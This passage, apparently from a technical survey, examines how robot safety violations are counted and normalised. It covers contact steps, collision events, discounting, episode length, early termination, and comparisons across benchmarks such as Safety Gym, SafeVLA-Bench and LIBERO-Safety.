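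Some policies also choose how long to hold each action, as in *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025). The paper's four-legged robot queried its policy 16.7 times a second while standing still and up to 50 times a second after a push. With a contact cost of 1 per query, a second of contact would add about 17 to the total while the robot stood still and up to 50 while it recovered. The robot could also lower its total by querying less often while touching something. *TARC* budgets queries only to save computation. A designer who wants to limit both computation and contact should count the contact cost at each step of the fixed control clock.

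### Discounting

A discount factor $\gamma$ applies per step, so how many seconds ahead it reaches depends on the control frequency. This reach is usually measured by the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100 steps, or 10 seconds at 10 Hz and 2 seconds at 50 Hz. Keeping the 10-second horizon at 50 Hz requires $\gamma = 0.99^{1/5} \approx 0.998$.

A designer usually starts from a tolerated share of unsafe steps and needs a discounted budget. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give a conversion for 0-or-1 costs. If $d_{\text{rate}}$ is the tolerated share and an episode has $N$ steps, then

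$$d = d_{\text{rate}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} \approx \frac{d_{\text{rate}}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, at most 10% of steps could be unsafe and $\gamma = 0.99$, so $d = 0.1/0.01 = 10$. Episodes had up to 1,000 steps, which makes $\gamma^N$ negligible. For a 200-step episode, the full formula gives 8.7, so leaving out $\gamma^N$ would make the limit about 15% too high.

The shortcut doesn't include the control frequency. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.99 and contacts are spread evenly, a policy like A, which spends 2% of its time in contact, has a discounted cost of about 1.7 in a 20-second episode at 10 Hz and 2.0 at 50 Hz. Its undiscounted cost rises fivefold. A discounted budget can therefore seem unaffected by the new control frequency, even though its horizon has shrunk from 10 seconds to 2. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.998 at 50 Hz keeps the horizon at 10 seconds, and the 10%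 limit then becomes a budget of about 50.

Ma and colleagues state that the conversion assumes unsafe steps occur uniformly over the sampled steps. When they don't, the same number of contact steps can produce very different discounted costs. In an episode of 1,000 steps with 100 contact steps, exactly the tolerated 10%, the discounted cost is 63 if all the contact comes at the start and less than 0.01 if it all comes at the end. As with a discounted flag, late contact adds almost nothing to the total.

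Methods that track the remaining budget can magnify the error. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) updates the budget at every step as $z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the unspent budget in terms of the current step, so the budget grows while the robot touches nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a starting budget of 5, ten seconds without contact raise it to 14 at 10 Hz and to about 760 at 50 Hz. Even endless contact has a discounted cost of at most 100, so the constraint permits any amount of contact after about 30 contact-free seconds at 10 Hz, or about six at 50 Hz.

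### Episode length

Suppose new contacts start at random, independently of each other, at a constant rate $h$ per second. The chance that an episode of $T$ seconds contains at least one is

$$P(\text{flag}) = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

With $h = 0.01$, or one contact per 100 seconds on average, this gives:

| Episode length | Expected collision events | Flagged episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s | 0.1 | 9.5% |
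| 60 s | 0.6 | 45% |
| 300 s | 3.0 | 95% |

A paper could therefore report the same robot behaviour as a 9.5% or a 95% violation rate. Event counts, contact steps and contact seconds grow in proportion to episode length, so a fixed per-episode limit on any of them becomes six times stricter when episodes go from 10 seconds to 60.

Unequal time limits are common even within one study. *Muninn* allows 60 seconds for picking and stacking and 90 seconds for inserting a peg, and flags a run for any violation. If contacts occurred at a rate of 0.01 per second in every task and each run lasted to its limit, 45% of the 60-second runs and 59% of the 90-second runs would be flagged.

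The formula can convert published results to another episode length only if contacts are independent and the risk is constant. A flag rate $F$ at length $T$ then becomes $1-(1-F)^{T'/T}$ at length $T'$, so 5% at 20 seconds would become 14% at 60 seconds. Policy C averages 1.5 events per episode, which would flag 78% of episodes if they were independent, but its events come in bursts and only 5% of its episodes have any. The risk may also be concentrated in one moment, such as the reach past the glass, in which case a longer time limit adds almost no contacts.

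### Ending an episode early

If the episode ends at the first step in contact, it can have at most one contact step and one event, so the sum of its step costs equals its episode flag. The average sums for A, B and C would then be 0.10, 0.50 and 0.05, and a budget of 25 contact steps would have no effect. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) ends its training episodes at the first collision, so a 0-or-1 collision cost could not add up to more than 1 in any of them.

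An intermediate rule ends the episode after $K$ collisions. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) trained navigation policies this way, with $K$ between 2 and 50. Small values of $K$ sped up early learning and raised success, while large values lowered final success. The rule also caps the number of events counted per episode. With $K = 5$, each of C's bursts of thirty contacts would stop at five, and C's average would fall from 1.5 events per episode to 0.25, below B's 1.0.

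Stopping robots after a collision can also change which policy looks better at the task. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested two controllers for a group of four robots, without retraining, both with and without the ability to recover from collisions. With recovery, the first controller explored 20.38 sectors on average and the second 19.44. When a collision stopped a robot permanently, the averages were 11.48 and 13.61. The paper attributes the reversal to the second controller's better obstacle avoidance. The drop in exploration also shows how much activity the stopping rule removed, and a stopped robot can't hit anything else.

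Success and timeouts also affect exposure, because they determine when an episode ends. If two arms each start 0.01 contacts per second, but one fetches the mug in 10 seconds and the other in 40, the first has 9.5% of its episodes flagged and the second 33%. The arms are equally dangerous per second, but the faster one is safer per mug, which is the more useful comparison for someone who needs a fixed number of mugs fetched.

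In one comparison in *SRL-MPC* (2026), which steers groups of robots past each other, two controllers had zero observed collisions. One timed out in 71% of episodes and the other in none. Each timed-out episode ran the full 500 steps, so the first controller had more time to collide, though it may have made little progress for much of that time.

Dividing by running time corrects for some of this. If contacts occur independently at a constant rate, total events divided by total seconds gives that rate for any time limit, even when each episode stops at its first contact. At 0.01 contacts per second, 100 such episodes would yield about 9.5 contacts in 950 seconds with a 10-second limit, and about 95 contacts in 9,500 seconds with a 300-second limit. The correction fails for C because stopping at the first contact removes 29 of the 30 contacts in each burst but at most 20 seconds of running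 time.

A robot can lower its cost rate, which is total cost divided by total control steps, without reducing contact. An arm with 5 contact steps in 100 has a rate of 5%, and it can halve that by waiting motionless and out of contact for another 100 steps. The rate also depends on how episodes are averaged. If one episode has 10 contact steps in 100 and another has none in 900, the pooled rate is 1%, but the mean of the two episodes' rates is 5%.

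### Why rescaling doesn't predict a new run

These calculations take the same motion and change only how often it is recorded. A robot controlled at a different frequency also moves differently. An arm travelling at 0.5 m/s covers up to 5 cm before its next decision at 10 Hz, but only 1 cm at 50 Hz. B's brushes last one control step at 10 Hz, which is about as short as the policy can make them. Rescaling predicts five steps per brush at 50 Hz, but a policy trained at that frequency might pull away after one. A's four-second leans have little to do with reaction time, so the rescaled figure for A could be about right.

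A policy can also simply fail at a frequency it wasn't trained for. Cui and colleagues took VLAs trained at 20 Hz and ran them at other rates. On one set of tasks, with 500 episodes per rate, the success rates of two models were:

| | 5 Hz | 10 Hz | 20 Hz | 25 Hz | 50 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.2% | 60.2% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 77.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 31.6% | 90.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.0% |

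In a replay of one chunk of eight OpenVLA-OFT actions from the same starting state, the hand moved 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz, because the slower rate gave the arm time to complete more of each commanded movement. At 5 Hz the model also went 1.6 seconds without a new image. This is only one chunk, and the benchmark measures success, not contact, but an arm that moves 17 cm without a new image will probably hit things it would have missed at 20 Hz. Rescaling the 20 Hz contact log would not account for those collisions.

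Recent experiments on control frequency mostly report success or reward. An exception is *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), whose measures included collisions and the distance between robots. It took a policy trained at 20 Hz and ran it in simulation at 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 Hz, ten times per setting. At higher frequencies, the robots generally kept farther apart and travelled less for each part they handled. Greater spacing suggests a lower risk of collision, but it isn't a count of harm. The laser scanner updated only 34.2 times a second, so at 60 and 120 Hz the policy issued many commands without a new scan.

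Feng and colleagues varied the control step in training. In their hardest driving test, two cars must pass each other at a bottleneck and reach their goals within 8 seconds without colliding. The success rate was 82.0% with steps of 0.025 seconds, 99.7% with 0.05, 93.5% with 0.075, 96.3% with 0.1, almost 100% with 0.125 and 0.15, and 78.8% with 0.3. They attribute the poor result at 0.3 seconds to an inaccurate representation of the physics. With steps of 0.025 seconds, the policy makes 320 decisions in 8 seconds, and errors in the learned safety estimate can build up from one decision to the next. The table doesn't include the spread across training runs, so the dip at 0.075 and 0.1 seconds may be noise, but the drops at 0.025 and 0.3 seconds are large.

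Metelli and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. Faster control gives a policy more chances to act, but each action has so little effect that a learning algorithm needs more data to tell good actions from bad ones. Changing the frequency also affects some methods more than others. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) cut the decision rate from 31.25 to 7.8 Hz and retrained every controller. Its own method largely kept its performance, while the others lost more. A safety ranking at one frequency may therefore not hold at another, even when the way harm is counted doesn't depend on frequency.

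The table below is for a fixed policy. The frequency column applies if the motion stays the same, and the length column applies if the risk per second is constant.

| Count | Higher control frequency | Longer episodes | Ending at the first violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control steps in contact | Rises in proportion | Rises in proportion | Becomes the episode flag |
| Discounted contact steps, fixed $\gamma$ | Nearly unchanged if contacts are spread evenly, but covers fewer seconds | Levels off | Becomes a discounted flag |
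| Collision events | Unchanged if the log misses no contact or break and the merge gap is in seconds | Rises in proportion | Becomes the episode flag |
| Episode flag | Unchanged if the log misses no contact | Rises towards 100% | Unchanged |
| Contact duration | Unchanged, apart from rounding to whole steps | Rises in proportion | Shrinks to one control step or less |
| Share of steps in contact | Unchanged, apart from rounding | Unchanged | Usually falls |
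| Events per control step | Falls in proportion | Unchanged | Unchanged only if contacts are independent |
| Events per second of running time | Unchanged, on the same conditions as events | Unchanged | Unchanged only if contacts are independent |

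## What published benchmarks count, and whether their results can be compared

To convert a published violation rate to another unit, a reader needs to know the rate's denominator, how long a step lasts, how long an episode can run and what happens after a violation. Benchmarks differ on all of these, and their papers often leave some out.

### Safety Gym and the cost rate

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding things such as fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving "gremlins" and hazards. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can pass through. Entering one adds as much cost as hitting a vase, so a robot can accumulate cost without touching anything.

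Each kind of unsafe element has its own cost signal. At each step, the software either adds these signals or records a 1 if any of them is nonzero. A robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard has a cost of 2 under the first setting and 1 under the second. Ray and colleagues used the second in their experiments, with an undiscounted sum, a limit of $d = 25$ and episodes of exactly 1,000 steps. The limit therefore allows 25 unsafe steps, but they don't give the length of a step in seconds. Those 25 steps would last 2.5 seconds at 10 Hz and half a second at 50 Hz.

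They report the average cost per episode, and also the cost rate $\rho$ (total cost divided by total steps) over the whole of training. If every episode has $T$ steps, the average training episode meets the budget when

$$\rho\,T \le d$$

With their settings, this means $\rho \le 0.025$. Two of the three robots trained for 10 million steps, so each could take up to 250,000 unsafe steps during training and still meet the condition.

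Ray and colleagues call the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" but argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events and that, unlike total cost, the rate can be compared across training runs of different lengths. They also considered counting only the cost above the budget. By that measure, a run with a cost of 25 in every episode, which is within the budget, looks as good as a run with no cost, although equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk.

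They admit two weaknesses in the cost rate. A run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and a much longer run can "average away" bad behaviour at the start. Suppose 10% of the first million steps are unsafe and 1% of all later steps. The cost rate is 5.5% after two million steps and 1.9% after ten million, which is within the 2.5% limit even though both totals include the same 100,000 unsafe steps from the first million.

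The cost rate $\rho$ is more useful than $d$ for comparing benchmarks, because a reader can interpret $\rho = 0.025$ without knowing how long a step lasts, but needs to know this to interpret $d = 25$.

Their summary tables are harder to convert into unsafe steps because each result is divided by that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores the cost. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier added had a normalised cost rate of 0.245 across the 18 environments. Converting that figure requires plain PPO's cost rate in each environment.

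### Manipulation benchmarks with a safety measure

Common benchmarks for robot arms record whether the robot finished the task. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticises BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household chores, for scoring only where the objects end up. Several newer benchmarks measure what happens during the task, but each uses its own unit.

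**VLA-Arena** has 170 tasks in 11 suites, five of them about safety, and shares several authors with SafeVLA. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that every task definition includes its safety constraints, and that violations add to a single cost summed along the run. This is close to the Safety Gym convention, so the total depends on both control frequency and episode length. Researchers can also use the benchmark without reporting the cost. *LoopVLA* (2026) tested its model on VLA-Arena's easiest level, including safety tasks, and reported the average success rate, which does not measure harm.

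**ForesightSafety-VLA**, by Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), has 66 scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and table edges. For each type of hazard $k$, the software calculates a safety margin $q_k$ at every step, for instance the permitted contact force minus the measured force. A margin below zero is a violation. A margin between zero and a threshold $\epsilon_k$ is a warning, and the cost already starts there:

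$$CC = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k\big(\max(0,\; \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big)$$

Here $w_k$ is a weight and $g_k$ is a function that grows as the margin shrinks, so a robot that passes close to a hot pan without touching it accumulates cost. The benchmark also counts exposure, the number of steps with at least one margin below its warning threshold. A step near both a hot pan and the table edge adds two terms to the cost but counts only once toward exposure. In one successful episode, a robot lifting a pot spent about 62% of its time in a warning or violation zone but crossed a hard limit only briefly.

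The results tables give a "normalized" cost, but Lyu and colleagues don't say what they divided by. The obvious guess is the number of steps, $T$, because their adjusted success rate multiplies each safe success by $e^{-CC/T}$. However, the printed numbers are hard to reconcile with this guess. ACT, the weakest of the four policies in the main table, has a safe success rate of 0.20 and an adjusted rate of 0.12, so the average multiplier is 0.6. That requires an average $CC/T$ of at least 0.51 across its safe successes, or 0.44 with the most favourable rounding. The printed cost, averaged over all episodes, is 0.39. Either ACT's safe successes have a higher cost per step than its other episodes, which would be odd, or the table uses a different normaliser.

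Readers can't work out the number of contact steps from this cost, even with the normaliser, because the paper describes $g_k$ only in general terms and doesn't list the weights. The paper's outcome rates are easier to use because they divide all episodes into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures.

**LIBERO-Safety** (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. It ends an episode at the first violation and counts the episode as a failure, so a successful episode has no violations. A violation can be a contact between the robot and a protected object, or a gripper force above a set maximum. Because the episode ends there, the benchmark can't measure how long a contact lasts or how many more would have followed.

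It also reports a "collision rate", the share of episodes that end in a collision. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the same term means collision events divided by timesteps. If ten episodes last 300 steps each and the only collision ends one of them, the first definition gives 10% and the second about 0.03%.

**SafeLIBERO** comes from *VLSA* (2025), which adds a safety layer to an existing VLA without retraining it. Fan and colleagues compared public descriptions of eleven safety benchmarks and methods, including SafeLIBERO, and found published thresholds for only three. They list SafeLIBERO's severity scale and thresholds as unspecified.

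Some benchmarks use units that don't correspond to contact counts. In OopsieVerse (Fan et al.), contact, heat and liquid reduce an object's health from 100, and a task counts as safely completed only if every object's health stays above 95. ManiSkill-HAB caps the cumulative collision force. If the software adds up forces at every step, this cap becomes stricter at higher control frequencies, as a step budget does.

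### SafeVLA-Bench

SafeVLA-Bench comes from Fan and colleagues, a different team from the one that made SafeVLA. They keep the tasks and success criteria of existing benchmarks, record each run, and score it for safety afterwards. They tested 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, for a total of 22,500 episodes.

The scoring uses eight types of condition. For example, contact force must stay below 200 N, an object that isn't part of the task must stay within 5 mm of its starting position, and the arm must not touch itself. Each condition applies only where it makes sense, so the robot must keep a held object within 15° of its original orientation, but not when the task is to slide a wine bottle into a rack. An episode is unsafe if the robot breaks any applicable condition at any step.

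The benchmark reports three safety measures alongside success:

- The **safety rate** is the share of all episodes without a violation.
- The **success-but-unsafe rate** is the share of all episodes that succeed but contain a violation.
- The **Violation Severity Index** measures how far the worst violation in an episode exceeds its limit.

For a condition with limit $\tau$ and a "severe" level $s$, a measured peak of $x$ above the limit has a depth of

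$$\min\Big(1,\; \frac{x-\tau}{s-\tau}\Big)$$

For contact force, $\tau$ is 200 N and $s$ is 400 N. A peak of 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5, and 400 N or more scores 1. Each episode's score is its highest on any condition, or 0 if the episode is safe, and the index is the average over all episodes. An episode with fifty 300 N impacts therefore scores 0.5, the same as an episode with one. Pushing an object 10 mm scores 1, the same as a 400 N impact, but Fan and colleagues warn that equal scores don't mean equal harm.

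#### Unsafe episodes and unsafe successes

Fifteen of the 18 policies on LIBERO succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, and between 18% and 28% of their episodes were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of successful episodes were unsafe. The first range is a share of all episodes, while the second is a share of successful episodes only. A paper could report any of three figures for the policy GR00T-N1.5 on RoboCasa-365 as the "violation rate": 59% of all episodes were unsafe, 56% of successful episodes were unsafe, and 26% of all episodes were both successful and unsafe.

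A policy can lower its success-but-unsafe rate by failing more often, because the rate is a share of all episodes. On RoboCasa-365, $\pi_0$ had the lowest rate, 12.3%, but it succeeded in only 32.4% of episodes and had the worst severity index of the nine policies. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the most successful policy, had the highest rate, 37.7%, and succeeded in 81.9% of episodes. As a share of successful episodes, the rates were much closer, at 38% for $\pi_0$ and 46% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

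Counting only successes also misses many violations. Across the LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 runs, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones. These figures exclude five policies that they tested on different random scenes. They also checked whether some policies looked safe because they barely moved. In most combinations of policy and task suite, the robot touched something in every episode, and the share of episodes without contact never exceeded 7.2%.

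#### Thresholds and unavoidable violations

The results depend heavily on the force limit, which the team based on a standard for robots that work beside people. Re-scoring the same episodes with other limits gave these average safety rates:

| Force limit | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |

Policy rankings also changed, though less than these averages. With the 500 N limit, a different policy had the highest safety rate in all five task suites.

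Some tasks may be impossible to complete without what the benchmark counts as a violation. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy was unsafe. The robot may have to press on the drawer, or all the policies may have learned the same avoidable error. Fan and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. Either way, a violation rate that includes many such tasks reflects the tasks as much as the policy.

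#### Duration

SafeVLA-Bench also reports how long violations last, in control steps of 50 ms. In episodes with excessive force, the longest unbroken violation lasted a median of one step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365. In episodes where the robot pushed another object more than 5 mm, the median was 42 steps on LIBERO and 47 on RoboCasa-365.

These numbers measure different things. A force violation ends when the force drops, but a pushed object stays out of place after the robot lets go. If each step in violation added a cost of 1, a typical push on LIBERO would total about 42 and a typical blow 1. Training with that cost would mostly teach the robot not to move objects, which might not be what its designer wanted. A cost applied once for each newly displaced object, with a separate limit on force, would avoid this.

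Fan and colleagues also re-scored the runs, counting excessive force only if it lasted at least two consecutive steps. This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. Among the fifteen most successful LIBERO policies, the rate of unsafe episodes fell from 18–28% to 10–22%. The rate of unsafe successes on RoboCasa-365 fell from 38–56% to 26–46%. Two steps last 100 ms in these runs but would last 200 ms at 10 Hz.

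It is unclear whether the one-step violations are real impacts that matter. A 50 ms blow of more than 200 N could easily break a glass, but the team notes that the simulator smooths brief impacts and that their recorded strength is partly an artefact of the physics engine. A small test on a real arm doesn't resolve this, because the arm couldn't measure contact force. From video, the team found that four of 26 successful episodes were unsafe. In all four, the object slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box.

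#### Using the safety labels in training

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used the episode flag to improve the policy $\pi_{0.5}$. They paired safe and unsafe successful episodes that began from the same scene, and trained the model to prefer the safe one in each pair. Its safety rate rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and its severity index fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

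The starting safety rate of 85.0% is higher than the 75.5% that the same model scored on the same task suite in the main results. The training experiment used different initial scenes and a limit of 300 steps instead of 220. The longer limit can't by itself explain the higher rate, because it gives the robot more time to cause harm. The different scenes or chance probably explain it. The team rightly compares the trained models only with the 85.0% result.

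### The protocols side by side

| Benchmark | What it counts | Control frequency | Episode limit | After a violation | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Gym | Steps with any unsafe interaction | Not stated | 1,000 steps | Episode continues | Episodes, or all training steps for the cost rate |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | Weighted cost, steps at risk, episode flag | Not stated | Not stated | Episode continues | Episodes for the flag, unclear for the cost |
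| LIBERO-Safety | Episodes that end in a collision | Not in the evaluation protocol | Not in the evaluation protocol | Episode ends as a failure | Episodes |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Episode flag and worst violation | 20 Hz | 220 steps (11 s) on one LIBERO suite, otherwise set by the host benchmark | Episode continues | Episodes, or successes only |

None of the four benchmarks counts collision events, so none needs a merge gap. This avoids one source of disagreement, but readers can't tell from the results whether there was one long contact or many short ones.

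The frequency column assumes that a step has a fixed duration, which isn't always true. In the navigation simulator used by Pham and colleagues, the robot moves by discrete actions, such as a step forward or a turn. If the simulator doesn't assign a time to each action, collision steps can't be converted to seconds. Collisions per metre travelled would make more sense, though a robot pushing against a wall can add collisions without adding any distance. A policy that chooses how long to hold each command, like the one for the four-legged robot in *TARC*, also has steps of varying length, but the software can log how long each one lasts.

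### Two attempts at a common unit

The first conversion works because it needs only outcome counts, and stopping episodes at a violation doesn't change the outcome of episodes without one. Success in LIBERO-Safety therefore means the same as "safe success" in ForesightSafety-VLA. For SafeVLA-Bench, readers can calculate the same rate by subtracting the success-but-unsafe rate from the success rate.

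All three benchmarks tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its safe success rate was 79.7% (97.8% − 18.1%) on LIBERO in SafeVLA-Bench, 42% in ForesightSafety-VLA, and 54% on average over the twelve physical-safety settings of LIBERO-Safety, where it ranged from 1.3% to 80.0%. These percentages have the same unit, but the tasks, safety limits and training data differ, so they don't show that one benchmark's robots are safer than another's.

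The share of unsafe episodes was more similar, at 19.9% for OpenVLA-OFT in SafeVLA-Bench and 21% in ForesightSafety-VLA. However, the robot completed its task in almost all of the unsafe episodes in SafeVLA-Bench (18.1 of 19.9 percentage points) and failed in most of those in ForesightSafety-VLA (15 of 21). Without episode lengths for ForesightSafety-VLA, it is also impossible to tell whether the robots were equally dangerous per minute.

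LIBERO-Safety and SafeVLA-Bench both tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on tabletop tasks but counted different events. In LIBERO-Safety, 2.7% of episodes with familiar, stationary obstacles ended in a collision. In SafeVLA-Bench, 1.0% of episodes on the LIBERO-Spatial suite contained a force above 200 N. A useful common unit would be violations per minute of running time, counting at most one violation per episode.

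The calculation for SafeVLA-Bench starts from the limit of 220 steps at 20 Hz, or 11 seconds. If every episode ran to the limit, the rate would be

$$\frac{0.010}{11\ \text{s}} \times 60 \approx 0.055 \text{ per minute}$$

Episodes that succeed early are shorter, so this is a minimum. The exact rate depends on the average running time, which the published tables don't include.

The *LIBERO-Safety* paper gives an average execution time of 361.7, in a column labelled in seconds. That would make the collision rate about 0.0045 per minute, less than a tenth of the SafeVLA-Bench minimum. But six minutes seems far too long for a robot to move one object across a table. If the number is a count of control steps at 20 Hz, the average time is 18 seconds and the rate is 0.09 per minute. LIBERO-Safety would then have the higher rate only if SafeVLA-Bench episodes lasted more than 6.7 seconds on average,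 and their running time is missing.

Three problems would remain even with the correct times. First, the execution time in LIBERO-Safety may be an average over all episodes or only over successes. Second, one benchmark counts any contact with a protected object, while the other counts only forces above 200 N, so a light touch is a violation only in the first. Third, 1.0% of 200 episodes is two episodes. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by the method that Fan and colleagues use for their proportions, runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, which is wide enough that the comparison could reverse even without any confusion over units.

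### What a paper needs to report

Most of the missing facts would fit in a few lines. For its results to be convertible, a paper should give at least:

- **The step.** Its duration in seconds, or a statement that actions have no fixed duration. For contact readings, also whether each one covers every physics update in the step or only the last.
- **The violation.** Which contacts count, the force or distance limit, and the minimum duration if there is one.
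- **The episode.** The time limit, what happens after a violation, and the average running time over all episodes, including failures.
- **The counts.** The number of episodes and how many fall into each combination of success and safety. These should be whole numbers, so that readers can calculate uncertainty.
- **The formula for any cost.** Its weights, discount factor and normaliser, and whether simultaneous violations add up.
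- **The merge gap**, in seconds, if the paper counts collision events.

With these facts, a reader can convert a result as far as its own count allows.

Publishing the step-by-step record would remove even that limit. The record format in SafeVLA-Bench includes the step length, the contact forces and the position of each object at every step. Fan and colleagues tested adding a new safety condition to runs they had already recorded. Scoring 600 episodes took 1.3 seconds on a single processor core, without rerunning the robot or the simulator. But they couldn't find a defensible threshold for the new condition, so they left the condition out of their main results.

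## Studies that count the same robot runs in several ways

Two benchmarks may report different violation rates because the robots differ or only because the counting methods do. Three studies from 2026 avoid this ambiguity by counting the same runs in more than one way. A fourth study defines harmful contact by two thresholds and works out how they compare. All the counts discussed here come from simulation.

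### Fewer collision steps, more collision events

VLN-SAFE, the benchmark by Pham and colleagues, tests navigation robots in 3D scans of real buildings. An episode succeeds if the robot stops within 3 metres of its goal, and it ends after at most 500 actions, mostly steps forward and turns. Suppose the robot stands at $p_t$, the policy commands a move to $p^*_t$, and the robot ends up at $p'_t$. The simulator marks a collision step if

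$$\lVert p'_t - p_t \rVert^2 + 10^{-5} < \lVert p^*_t - p_t \rVert^2$$

A step is marked as a collision when the robot moved less far than commanded because the full move would have taken it off the walkable floor. The simulator doesn't compute an impact. The mark doesn't include force, speed or type of obstacle, so grazing a sofa and ramming a glass cabinet each add one collision step.

When an obstacle blocks a move, the simulator's usual setting lets the robot slide along it. If sliding is disabled, the robot stays roughly where it was, and a policy that keeps choosing "forward" can press against the same wall for hundreds of actions.

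Pham and colleagues added a guard, a piece of software between the policy and the simulator that can cancel a forward move. It cancels a move in two situations:

- The depth cameras show less than 5 cm of clearance at the point where the move would end.
- The robot has already tried to move forward from the same spot in the same direction, and moved less than 1 cm.

The guard then turns the robot towards a clearer heading, tries one step forward and returns control to the policy. The team ran five policies through the same 1,839 episodes with and without the guard. With sliding disabled, the averages per episode were:

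| Policy | Collision steps, without → with guard | Collision events, without → with guard | Steps per event, without → with guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMA | 299.8 → 6.3 | 3.63 → 5.78 | 83 → 1.1 |
| StreamVLN | 201.5 → 6.8 | 46.78 → 6.29 | 4.3 → 1.1 |
| ETPNav | 21.1 → 3.0 | 2.15 → 2.51 | 9.8 → 1.2 |
| OmniNav | 18.7 → 7.1 | 3.36 → 6.27 | 5.6 → 1.1 |
| ETP-R1 | 18.1 → 3.2 | 2.60 → 2.65 | 7.0 → 1.2 |

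The guard removed 98% of CMA's collision steps but increased its collision events by 59%. A paper that reported only one of these numbers could make the guard look like either a near-complete fix or a hazard.

The two counts disagree because the guard changes how long each contact lasts. The last column shows this average length, which is the first count divided by the second. CMA pressed against an obstacle for an average of 83 actions at a time without the guard, but for only about one action with it. The robot then turns, tries again and often hits something else nearby, so one long press becomes several short contacts. The guard itself causes some of these contacts. Its escape moves accounted for 49–62% of the remaining collision steps, which happened at boundaries the depth cameras couldn't see.

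StreamVLN's event and step counts both improved because its contacts were already short and numerous. Without the guard, CMA and StreamVLN were both stuck for much of the time and ran out of actions in 63% and 53% of episodes, respectively. But CMA's time against obstacles counted as fewer than four events per episode, while StreamVLN's counted as 47. StreamVLN probably kept turning slightly and pressing against the obstacle again, since any turn ends an event. The two therefore had very different event counts, though their step counts were fairly close.

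The pattern also appeared on a second set of routes, which were longer and used a different robot body. There, the guard removed 94% of collision steps for both policies tested, while events went from 3.60 to 3.54 for one and from 3.22 to 3.50 for the other. The pattern was weaker with sliding enabled, where robots rarely get stuck. Three of the four policies tested with sliding had fewer collision steps and fewer events, while the fourth, CMA, again had fewer steps (27.2 to 3.2) but more events (1.54 to 2.20).

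### A reversal between two safety rules

Pham and colleagues also tested each of the guard's two rules separately on ETP-R1, again with sliding disabled:

| Guard | Collision steps | Collision events | Success rate | Episodes that succeed without contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.1 | 2.60 | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Repeat rule only | 4.4 | 3.51 | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth rule only | 13.2 | 2.05 | 52.9% | 39.2% |
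| Both | 3.2 | 2.65 | 57.4% | 39.2% |

The repeat rule alone has a third as many collision steps as the depth rule alone, but 1.7 times as many collision events. These measurements show the same reversal as the theoretical example of policies A and B, where long leans looked better by event count and brief brushes looked better by step count.

The repeat rule shortens contacts but doesn't prevent the first one, because it can't act until the robot has been blocked once at that spot. The depth rule prevents many first contacts, but it can't detect boundaries the cameras miss, so the robot may keep pressing against them.

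A designer who could use only one rule would choose the repeat rule if the budget limited collision steps, and the depth rule if it limited collision events. The robot has the fewest collision steps with both rules, but it has fewer collision events with the depth rule alone than with both.

### When the merge gap matters

Pham and colleagues found that 51–71% of the collision events that remained with the guard were within 12 actions of another event. Merging these left 0.95 to 2.81 events per episode, depending on the policy, which was below each policy's count without the guard. By this measure, the guard no longer increases collisions for CMA, ETPNav or OmniNav, although merging may not resolve the disagreement between the counts.

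However, the paper doesn't say whether the counts without the guard were also merged. If they weren't, the comparison favours the guard, because StreamVLN's 47 short events per episode, for instance, might merge into only a few. The result does show that many of the extra events are close together, but a fair test needs the same merge gap with and without the guard.

In another study, the merge gap made no difference. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, introduced faults into a simulated arm that had to pick up a block and place it elsewhere. The safety monitor checks the simulation 240 times a second and groups its warnings into incidents, with a merge gap of 15 steps, or 62.5 milliseconds.

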